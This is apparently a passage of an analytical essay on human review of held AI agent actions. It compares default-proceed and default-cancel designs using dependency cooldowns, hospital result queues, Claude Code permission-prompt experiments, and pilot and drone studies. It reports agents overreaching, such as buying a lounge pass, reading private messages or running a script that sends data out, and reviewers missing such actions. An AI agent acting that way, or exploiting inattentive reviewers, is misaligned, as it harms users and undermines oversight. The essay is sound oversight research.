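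Both counts include only attacks that somebody eventually found. They miss malicious code that nobody has noticed yet, and a cooldown doesn't protect against that code either. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* makes this point and adds that a cooldown delays urgent fixes as well as attacks. Sonatype accepts a short delay as a fallback layer. It sells tools for managing the risk in open-source packages, so it has a commercial reason to want customers to do more than wait.

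No one has shown that waiting protects projects by comparing those that wait with those that don't. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, studied 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them had adopted its cooldown, most often set to seven days. The researchers warn that adoption isn't evidence that the cooldown prevents harm, and that seven days being common doesn't make it the right length.

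In July 2026, GitHub gave Dependabot a default three-day cooldown without waiting for such a study. *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (GitHub, 2026) explains that a short delay gives maintainers and the wider community time to catch a bad release. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) found that over sixteen weeks of that year, more package tools added cooldowns than any other new feature.

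### Who does the watching

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson argues that people who use cooldowns rely on others to get hacked first. Those who never configured one become "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers", and everyone else learns of an attack when it hits them. Paterson accepts that most attacks come to light within a few days and that waiting helps the person who waits, but objects to making it everyone's standard practice, because it is unclear who would find the malicious code if everyone waited a week.

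According to Brockmeier, Woodruff replies that most of the people watching for malware are not its victims. Security companies earn money by finding malware quickly, and they scan new packages whether or not anyone has installed them. Woodruff also doubts that everyone will ever adopt cooldowns, because some people always want the newest version.

The two disagree about how many attacks a scanner flagged before the malicious code had harmed anybody, which someone could count. If scanners find most attacks, *c* stays high even when everybody waits. If victims find most of them, each person who adopts a cooldown lowers *c* slightly for everyone else, and with universal adoption the damage would start a week later. The median of 3.1 hours is compatible with either case, since a popular package can reach many victims in three hours.

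Paterson would rather put the delay in the registry. In an *upload queue*, the registry accepts a new version but waits some days before releasing it to the public, so that scanners, volunteers and the package's own maintainers can examine it. The registry would notify the maintainers of the coming release, and a maintainer who had released nothing would know at once that someone had stolen the credentials. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, already makes new packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. Woodruff agrees that upload queues would be better but thinks instant publishing is hard to take away now that developers are used to it.

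The useful part of Paterson's proposal for held agent actions is the notice. A delay protects much more when the system notifies the one person who would know if something were wrong.

### Clocks that fail

A cooldown protects only if the tool applies it. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how a contributor to Nx, a set of tools for building software, installed a malicious package in May 2026 that was 77 minutes old. The project had a seven-day cooldown in its settings, but it used an old version of pnpm, a JavaScript package manager, that predated the setting and skipped the check. Credentials stolen in the attack contributed to a malicious release of an Nx extension a week later. Newer versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error on a setting they don't recognise.

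Even a current tool may install a package version that is still in its cooldown. Since version 11, pnpm has applied a one-day cooldown by default, but Santos-Grueiro points out that it installs a younger version if no suitable one is old enough. In recent pnpm versions, users who set the cooldown explicitly get a strict one, and pnpm refuses to install the younger version.

A waiting period can also start from the wrong date. For one type of component, Dependabot counts from the day a developer recorded the code rather than the day of its release, so according to Nesbitt a version prepared 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown immediately. An attacker who could add a file to an old, trusted release might avoid the wait in a similar way. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new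 files for releases more than 14 days old, although PyPI knew of no confirmed attack of this kind. Similarly, if an agent edits a held email 50 minutes into a one-hour wait, the wait should start again, or reviewers will have only ten minutes to read a message that the log shows as an hour old.

### What the wait costs, and where it carries over

A cooldown disrupts harmless actions much less than default-cancel does. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company that blocked its staff from downloading releases from public registries until they were seven days old. In twelve days, the rule blocked 71 downloads. The ones Jurković checked were ordinary releases of well-known packages, and developers used slightly older versions until the wait ended. Under default-cancel, those releases would have stayed blocked unless someone approved them.

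The serious drawback of a waiting period is that it can delay security fixes. Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, supports the practice but notes that when an update repairs a vulnerability, attackers can keep exploiting it during the delay. For that reason, Dependabot exempts security updates from its cooldown, and several tools lift the delay when someone publishes a warning about the version a project already has. Readers of Brockmeier's article pointed out that if an upload queue lets maintainers skip the wait by marking a release as urgent, a malicious maintainer can do so too.

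Most held agent actions have no outside scanners like the security companies. Only the marketing manager's own company can see the Friday email, so *c* is close to zero however long the email waits. An automated reviewer could read it in seconds, but the remaining 59 minutes would add no protection unless new information arrived.

There are exceptions. An agent that installs packages can benefit from the same cooldown as a human developer. An agent about to send a payment to a supplier's new bank account might benefit from a few days' delay if the supplier is told of the change and can say it never requested one.

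In other cases the alarm comes from the action itself. A pause in Argo Rollouts produces evidence because 10 percent of the traffic is already going to the new version, but a fully held action produces none. Sophos found that intruders took data only 1.87 hours before the victim detected the attack. A two-hour hold on outgoing transfers would have helped only if something other than the theft set off the alarm, because otherwise the hold would have delayed the alarm too.

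Paterson has had to decide this for agents in a side project called Soapstones, where AI agents leave one another notes on tasks such as looking up exchange rates. A malicious note could mislead every agent that reads it, and a careless one could expose the passwords of the agent's owner. Paterson therefore puts each note through two queues, one where moderators check it for attacks and one where the agent's owner checks that it is fit to share. Moderators may recognise an attack, but only the owner is likely to know that a harmless-looking string of characters is a private key.

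## Why do people stop checking what is waiting for them?

A manager who lets a bad email go out may never have opened the approval queue, or may have opened it, seen a request to email 4,000 customers, and clicked "approve" without reading the text. In the sums above, the first failure lowers attendance (*a*) and the second lowers detection (*d*). A reminder on the manager's phone might fix the first and worsen the second, because the manager would see more requests without having more time to read them.

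Research on coding agents deals mostly with careless approval, perhaps because the person who started the agent is often sitting in front of it. The best counts of queues that nobody opens come from hospitals.

### Queues that nobody opens

Musgrove Park Hospital in Somerset, England, releases test results on a system that records when a clinician first opens each one. Challen, Tsaneva-Atanasova and colleagues (2020), in *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting*, analysed three years of that log, covering 1,770,775 abnormal biochemistry and haematology results. The median time to first view was 89.8 minutes, so a one-hour waiting period would have ended before anyone saw most of them. After 30 days, 108,708 results (6.1 percent) were still unopened, though staff had read an unknown number of those on paper. Some results counted as reviewed may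 also have gone unread, because the researchers assumed that a clinician who opened a summary grid had reviewed every result from the previous 24 hours.

Just under 10 percent of results released on Friday afternoons stayed unopened, the highest share of the week. Despite thin staffing at night, clinicians were more likely to open a result released overnight than one released at midday, perhaps because tests ordered at night are more urgent. Staff opened results that matter within hours, such as the troponin test for heart damage, sooner and more reliably than vitamin B12 levels. Some results also went unopened because they were hard to find. When the hospital had first filed a result under a temporary or duplicate patient record, the unopened share was about four percentage points higher. Held agent actions could also go unreviewed if the approval queue is in a tool that its owner rarely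 opens.

The most dangerous results get faster attention. *Distribution and Hospital Information System Acknowledgment Timeliness of Critical Value Reports* covers a large hospital where staff must acknowledge each critical result on screen. They took more than 15 minutes to acknowledge 5.43 percent of these results and more than an hour for only 1.00 percent. The emergency department had the highest share of late acknowledgements, at 9.53 percent.

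A corporate security team's alert queue resembles a system that proceeds by default, because the suspicious activity behind an alert may continue if nobody investigates. Surveys differ on how many alerts go uninvestigated, but all report a high share. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) describes a survey of 250 professionals by the vendor Prophet Security, in which teams left an average of 28 percent of alerts uninvestigated for lack of time or staff. Sixty percent of respondents said that such an alert had later become a serious incident. BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026) reports that the Ponemon Institute surveyed 649 practitioners and found that organisations investigate only 37 percent of their daily alerts. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* cites a Vectra AI survey of 1,450 people in which 63 percent of alerts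 went unaddressed.

These figures are respondents' estimates rather than counts from logs, and each survey had a sponsor with something to sell. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) notes that Crogl, which commissioned the Ponemon survey, sells an AI platform for security teams. The size of the queue is also uncertain. The Ponemon respondents reported thousands of alerts a day, whereas *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 and notes that no standard benchmark exists. The surveys support the claim that security teams leave many alerts unopened, but I would not use any of their percentages in a calculation.

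There is even less data on quarantined email, which is a default-cancel queue. At Brandeis University, a filter holds suspected spam, sends each user a daily digest of what it has caught, and permanently deletes the messages after seven days. The university's *Email Digest* describes this rule but gives no count of the messages that expire unread. Companies could also count how often managers leave access reviews unanswered, when they are asked to confirm that employees still need their permissions.

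Agent suppliers have published approval rates but apparently not the share of requests that expire unopened. Many of their customers may not know that share. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 41 said they logged or audited the agents' actions.

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

There is more evidence about people who do open the request. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93 percent.

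A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it also compares them with plans, the outlines that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39 percent of plans. This shows that they don't approve everything, but it doesn't measure how well they spot harm, since a user may reject a safe plan simply because they prefer another approach.

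The 97 percent also leaves out prompts that users have switched off. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have at some point turned on the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

Users describe their own habits more favourably. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed 107 others about permissions. Of the 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. One interviewee complained that careful reading defeats the purpose of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

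Developers who carefully review an agent's code seem about as likely as others to approve its actions without close review. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they did this for seven types of action, from reading secret files to running destructive commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70 percent) than those who knew of none (43 percent). The researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, and the gap remained.

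Sometimes reading the prompt wouldn't help the user judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of the 290 reports it analyses partly to problems with user review. In 80 of them the user had let the agent run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script contains.

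### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To test whether people catch a dangerous request among harmless ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and thought they were in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

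Only 143 testers blocked the command, which is the 13.6 percent used in the earlier calculations. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped 6 that it allowed, and both missed another 110. Requiring both to approve a command would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone.

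Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. In the earlier example with 95 percent attendance, a fall in *d* from 17 to 5 percent would cut the harmful actions stopped from about 16 in 100 to 5 under default-proceed, and from about 21 to 10 under default-cancel.

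Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, not from following the same people as they tired. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to swap in the dangerous command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Developers working on their own projects have more reason to read the prompt, so 13.6 percent may be too low for ordinary work. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should, if anything, have made them read more carefully and raised the figure.

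Anthropic had an interest in the results, which it published in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The article reports how many dangerous commands each side blocked but not how many harmless ones, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command while doing something else, but I would not assume that the 13.6 percent figure holds in other settings.

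### A game full of threats

A much larger set of decisions comes from a browser game in which the player approves or denies a coding agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. Some commands are routine, such as running a project's tests, and others are threats, such as reading the player's saved cloud passwords. The player loses points for approving a threat or blocking a safe command.

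About 34 percent of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one in three of them. Seven percent of players approved every command. 35.2 percent caught every threat, but some of them did it by blocking nearly every command. Only 20.8 percent of all players caught every threat while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

Players missed threats more often when they were less obvious. They missed 11.7 percent of blatantly destructive commands but 35.0 percent of those that tried to access files such as stored credentials. The command they missed most often, at 64.7 percent, was "npm run analyze", which runs a script saved in the project. The log just above the prompt displayed that script, including the part that sent data to an outside address. Players also blocked 45 percent of requests to clear old build output, a normal step before a new build.

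Players caught about two in three threats, while Anthropic's testers caught about one in seven. The players had been told to look for threats and met them constantly, whereas the testers had no warning and met only one in a session. That probably explains some of the gap, but the commands and the people also differed, and one enthusiast may account for many of the 40,000 runs. Wauters concedes that threats are rare in real work.

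### People who wrote their own rules

A person can also read and understand a request and still approve something they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond them.

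One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred to the user the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. Before the day began, the third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

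| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreaching actions blocked, by user or rule | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left those decisions for later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, users had approved 133 themselves, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

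Approval fatigue is a poor explanation for this, because the group with rules answered far fewer prompts than the group that approved everything. It also spent slightly longer on each prompt, as Yan's totals work out at about nine seconds, against eight for people who approved every action. Users with strong objections had sometimes chosen "never", so those who still received prompts may have been more permissive. But that can't explain the whole gap, because the group also blocked fewer of the seven actions even when its "never" rules are counted. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's design can't test that.

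Not every approval was a mistake. The study counted an action as "overreach" if the assigned task didn't call for it. All 31 people whose rules led to a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, and in real life some of them might have been glad of it. The money and messages were imaginary, and Yan later recruited extra people only for the rule-writing group, although the result was similar without them. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved every action was statistically reliable.

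Before the study's simulated day, participants had said which actions the assistant should never take. In the rule-writing group, 56 of those actions later came up as prompts, and users approved 24 of them, which I find more troubling than the 133.

### Why attention fades

Three mechanisms probably contribute, and they don't all respond to the same remedy.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. The fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's experiment is the closest any study here comes to measuring it for agent prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6 percent of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking at them closely. Tiredness would produce a similar decline, but it should also affect how users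 judge plans. Users still reject 39 percent of plans, which fits habituation better because plans are less frequent and more varied.

The rarity of harmful requests also matters. In visual search studies, psychologists ask people to find a target, such as a forbidden object in an X-ray image of a bag, and vary how often one is present. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent raised the miss rate fourfold. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners, and in drivers looking for hazards.

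In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. If the same is true of permission prompts, telling reviewers to look harder won't help much. Researchers have tried more practical remedies, such as pairing searchers and making them respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven such manipulations in one set of experiments improved detection. That one inserted bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among the rare ones, but it also increased false alarms.

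The effect found with X-ray images may differ in size for commands. If it runs in the same direction, reviewers will miss a larger share of a better agent's harmful actions because they see fewer of them. Users could still be safer overall. If an agent's harmful actions fell from 100 to 10 and the reviewer's miss rate rose from 30 to 60 percent, 6 would get through instead of 30.

The last reason is that people come to rely on a system that is usually right. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks with a secretly compromised agent; 97 percent said they trusted AI agents, and only 8.6 percent noticed the attack. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators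 get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same happens to people who oversee agents, though theirs is a position paper that relies on other people's experiments.

Some of this neglect is reasonable. Suppose a flawless reviewer spends nine seconds on each prompt, roughly the pace in Yan's study. If one action in 100 is harmful, the reviewer catches one for every 15 minutes of reading, but at one in 10,000, each catch takes 25 hours. A developer who stops reading at that point may be right that harmful actions are rare but underestimate the damage one could do, such as deleting a production database.

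### Does the default change who looks?

None of these studies varied what happens when nobody answers. The default itself could plausibly affect attention, but the discussion that follows is mostly argument.

Under default-cancel, work stops when nobody checks the queue. If the Friday email lapses, someone will ask on Monday why the sale had so few customers, which gives the manager a reason to check next time or appoint a deputy. Under default-proceed, ignoring the queue has no consequences until something goes wrong. The email goes out, nobody complains, and the manager learns that the queue can be left alone. If one action in 100 is harmful, a manager who ignores the first 50 has about a 60 percent chance of seeing no harm, and by then not checking has become a habit.

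The argument holds only if somebody notices that the action was cancelled. A Brandeis student who never opens the quarantine digest won't miss a message they didn't know about. Similarly, an agent's work can be cancelled without anyone noticing if the agent proposed it on its own and nobody was waiting for it.

The nearest thing to a test comes from a hospital in Australia. *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results* (Li, Paoloni and colleagues, 2020) examined X-ray and scan reports for patients who had already left the emergency department. In April 2013, when senior doctors dealt with these reports ad hoc, there was evidence that a clinician had acknowledged 70.6 percent of the 1,654 reports. An outside panel reviewed the 157 abnormal reports with no such evidence and judged 54 clinically significant. The hospital then introduced a system that kept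 each report on a list until a doctor clicked to acknowledge it. In April 2014, doctors acknowledged all 1,423 reports.

Unfinished work therefore seems to get done when it is visible, but the hospital changed several things at once and had no control group. It made acknowledgement compulsory, and senior doctors took turns clearing the list in dedicated daily sessions. The hospital also didn't switch from one default to the other, because an unread report neither takes effect nor lapses. Experiments with pilots compare consent and exception more directly, but a pilot in a cockpit is already at work and can't leave the queue unchecked for a weekend.

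A click is also weak evidence that someone read the request. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies of critical-result alerts in which acknowledged results went without timely follow-up as often as unacknowledged ones. Cancelling by default could make approvals of agent actions similarly weak evidence of reading. If every unread request blocks somebody's work, the quickest way to resume it is to approve the request without reading it, or to switch the prompts off, as many Claude Code users have done.

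The earlier calculations assumed that people review held actions equally often and equally carefully under both designs. If the default changes how people review, default-cancel's advantage could disappear. For example, a default-proceed team that reviews only half of its held actions, but catches 60 percent of the harmful ones it reviews, would stop 30 of every 100 harmful actions. A default-cancel team that rushes through 95 percent of its queue and catches 13.6 percent of the harmful actions it reviews would stop about 18, including the 5 that are cancelled because nobody reviewed them.

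## Is requiring a yes safer than allowing a veto?

When nobody looks at a held action, requiring a yes is safer, because a harmful action can't run without one. When somebody does look, it's less clear which is safer, because reviewers might check a request more or less carefully when it needs their approval than when it will run unless they object. Researchers have studied both approval (called management by consent) and veto (management by exception) with pilots, air traffic controllers and drone operators. The few direct comparisons are small and only weakly favour consent.

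### What pilots say they want

In the late 1990s, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots about three approaches to cockpit automation: management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason.

Their preference shifted towards exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical. The point about non-critical tasks applies easily to held actions, since few people want to approve every file rename. The other two conditions carry over less easily, because a veto saves a busy pilot the effort of approving good actions, but the pilot still has to find the bad ones and has less time to do it.

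Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2 percent said automation had surprised them at some point. Many also said overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both. A veto gives little protection if it is too difficult to use, and may stop actions by accident if it is too easy.

The survey recorded pilots' preferences, which are a poor guide to safety because a pilot can value being asked and still say yes without noticing a problem.

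### Thirty pilots and eight faulty clearances

A *clearance* is an instruction from air traffic control, such as permission to descend to a certain altitude. Controllers traditionally give clearances by radio. With a data link, the clearance arrives as a message that the aircraft's computers can load into the navigation system. The pilot's consent may then be the last check before the aircraft turns or descends.

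Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to clearances, each descent with a different conflict to catch. Their earlier conference paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), defines two main kinds of conflict. In a *goal conflict*, the instruction is wrong, as when a controller tells the crew to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an *implementation conflict*, the automation carries out a clearance in a way the pilot doesn't expect, by doing too little, too much or something different.

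The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives the example of some flight computers that delete the altitude restrictions for an approach when a pilot enters a new landing runway. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing in the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the crew to obey the restrictions. Pilots often don't notice the deletion, because they look for the changes they asked for and find them.

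An agent's permission prompt can fail in the same way. Suppose the prompt asks the marketing manager to approve the Friday email but doesn't mention that the agent will also add every recipient to a weekly newsletter. The manager checks the text and the list, finds both correct, and says yes. Reading the prompt more carefully would not have revealed the newsletter signup.

People may miss information even when it is on the screen. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the right page still missed the error because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

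Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study, probably the same experiment with the 30 pilots, in which some crews had a system that loaded clearances automatically. Those pilots knew less about their aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, they reacted late or looked for a fault in the autopilot. Entering a clearance by hand is tedious, but it makes the pilot read the number. A person who approves an agent's finished work also skips the manual step that would make them read the details.

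Trust mattered too. Olson's dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), reports that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. The first result makes sense because a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question an instruction. The second is surprising, but perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation were busy watching it for faults and paid less attention to what it had been told to do.

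The experiment shows that even trained professionals who are present, awake and responsible for the outcome can be poor at detecting conflicts. It can't show whether a veto would have been better or worse, because all 30 pilots worked under consent. A pilot who doesn't notice a conflict has no reason to use a veto either.

### Controllers who could only step in

The best-known study of the other arrangement concerns a 1990s plan to let aircraft choose their own routes. Pilots would keep their distance from other traffic, and controllers would intervene only when something went wrong. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods tried out the controllers' role with four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher. The group worked through imaginary incidents on maps and still pictures of a future radar screen, using mock pages from a future rulebook.

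In one incident, a pilot reported starting to climb, and then the aircraft lost its radio and altitude reporting near two crossing streams of traffic. Nobody knew how high it was or where it would go. One controller proposed taking control of all the incoming aircraft, but the others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and would waste airspace. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would flood the controller with messages. Taking control of only the nearest aircraft would leave them mixed with others still choosing their own paths, and a general warning would be little use without the silent aircraft's altitude. One controller then asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?"

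Dekker and Woods describe this as a double bind. Controllers who intervene early have little evidence to justify the disruption and must restrict many aircraft, because they don't yet know which ones are in danger. But if they wait to find out, there may be no time left to help. Software with a fixed alarm threshold doesn't solve the problem, since designers tend to set the threshold too early or too late.

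Experience may not solve it either, because a controller who steps in early never finds out whether the aircraft would have stayed safely apart anyway. After enough interventions that seem needless, controllers may start to wait longer, until a close call makes them cautious again.

This was an exploratory study of six people, with no time limit and no group working under consent. It also concerned aircraft that were already moving, whereas a held action is easier to stop because it hasn't begun. The manager can veto the Friday email at 18:54 as completely as at 17:56, so a delay matters much less if the veto still arrives before the deadline. Delay matters more when the agent is partway through a series of actions. A veto on the seventh step of a data migration may leave half the records in the old system and half in the new one.

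The difficulty of justifying an early intervention does carry over. Someone who vetoes an email has to stop a colleague's campaign on a suspicion that no new evidence will confirm during the hour. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors were unsure how their intervention would interact with the machine's own corrections and frequently let problems escalate.

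When a reviewer hesitates and gives no answer, the action runs under default-proceed and is stopped under default-cancel. If *a* is the chance that anyone looks at a harmful action, and *h* is the chance that someone who looks has doubts but gives no answer, hesitation widens the gap between the two designs from 1 − *a* to 1 − *a* + *ah*. If reviewers look at 95 percent of actions and hesitate over one harmful action in ten, default-cancel stops about 14.5 more harmful actions in every 100 than default-proceed does. Without hesitation, the difference would be 5. None of these studies measured *h*, and it would be zero in a team whose reviewers always give an answer.

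### Drones with a 30-second veto

Drone researchers have compared the two arrangements more directly, because air forces want one operator to supervise several aircraft. The usual starting point is a 2002 experiment by Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper, in which one operator searched for targets with up to four simulated drones under manual control, consent or exception. According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), operators performed clearly better with consent than with either alternative. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reports that consent also appeared to give operators the best situational awareness and the most trust in the system.

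It is less clear whether a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and other colleagues replicated the 2002 result, because two reviews led by Cummings describe the follow-up differently. Cummings and colleagues cite both experiments as favouring consent, but Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that the second found no difference. Until someone settles the discrepancy, the 2002 result is one favourable experiment without a dependable replication.

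Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences in two half-hour sessions, a calm one with 7 unexpected events and a busy one with 13. Three participants used each of four versions of the software. In three versions, a drone fired only if the operator pressed the buttons to arm and fire. In the fourth, the computer showed a box that gave the operator up to 30 seconds to veto, then armed and fired by itself if the operator didn't.

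Occasionally, a message told the operator that a target was no longer to be attacked. In the veto version, the drone would destroy the target if the operator missed the message and did nothing. In the other three versions, it would circle until it received a command. This is close to comparing default-proceed with an indefinite hold, but unlike in an approval queue, the operators themselves gave the order to fire instead of approving a request.

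Operators destroyed eight withdrawn targets, seven of them in the busy session. The veto group made more of these errors than two of the other groups, and Cummings and Mitchell take this as a sign of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a computer proposes without looking for evidence against it. They advise against a veto system where a wrong action would have severe consequences, as with weapons.

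The advice may be right, but the experiment barely supports it. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (2005), a longer account by Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, gives a p-value of 0.878 for the effect of the software version on these errors, so chance alone would very often produce differences at least as large. The group with the most basic software, who fired every weapon themselves, also made more errors than the middle two groups. The report's summary still says that the veto version had more "catastrophic events" and doesn't mention how weak the evidence was.

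Mitchell and colleagues found that drones spent the least time waiting for attention in the veto version. In the busy session, the veto group also scored higher overall than one other group, whose software highlighted future periods of heavy work and suggested ways to avoid them. Cummings and Mitchell treat that group as roughly equivalent to consent, but its poor score is weak evidence against requiring a yes. Its members did badly mainly because they kept asking for changes to the schedule, which a plain approval button would not have encouraged.

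Cummings and colleagues give a real-world example from the war in Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system. It was operating by exception, meaning that it would fire unless its crew vetoed the engagement within about 15 seconds. Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training, so a crew asked for approval might have given it. But if approval had been required, nothing would have been launched when a crew didn't know what to do and did nothing.

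A reviewer under pressure won't necessarily defer to the machine. *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 101 students ran a simulated surveillance mission with several drones. A higher level of automation made the students depend on it more but didn't reduce their workload. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the students depended on the automation less when the tasks were more demanding. Conscientious students were especially likely to override it under the heavier load.

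Using both defaults in the same system may confuse reviewers about which one applies. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes experiments in which operators assigned jobs to drones and then changed the drones' routes. They worked faster when the two tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other wasn't. In a follow-up with a heavier workload, there were signs that operators were acting on false beliefs about how the automation was set. If unreviewed emails are sent at expiry but unreviewed payments are cancelled, a reviewer could make the same mistake and leave a bad email unanswered, believing that silence would stop it. Stating in each prompt what will happen if nobody answers can reduce this risk.

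### Pensions and organ donation

Defaults also matter outside control rooms. More employees save for a pension when their employer enrols them automatically than when they have to sign up. Countries that treat adults as organ donors unless they opt out count far more potential donors than countries where people have to register. In both cases, many people stay with the option they were given.

Some of this carries over to held actions. If people put off decisions about their own retirement for years, a manager may well leave an agent's request unanswered for an hour.

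But a high rate of staying with the default doesn't show why people stayed. Some employees read the pension leaflet and are happy with the default, others take it as the employer's advice, and others never open the envelope. These differences matter for a held action because only people who opened the request could have noticed a mistake in it.

A pension default also differs from an agent's held action because the employer chooses one scheme, usually with advice, and offers it to everyone. An agent writes a new action each time, and the rule that lets it run was set before anyone knew what the action would be. An employee's good result from staying in a sound pension scheme is therefore no reason to expect an agent's unread email to be sound.

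The time limits for objecting also differ. An employee who overlooks the pension letter can usually leave the scheme later. Organ donation is irreversible, but doctors in many opt-out countries still speak to the family first, which adds a human check. Under default-proceed, the Friday email goes out at 18:55 without one.

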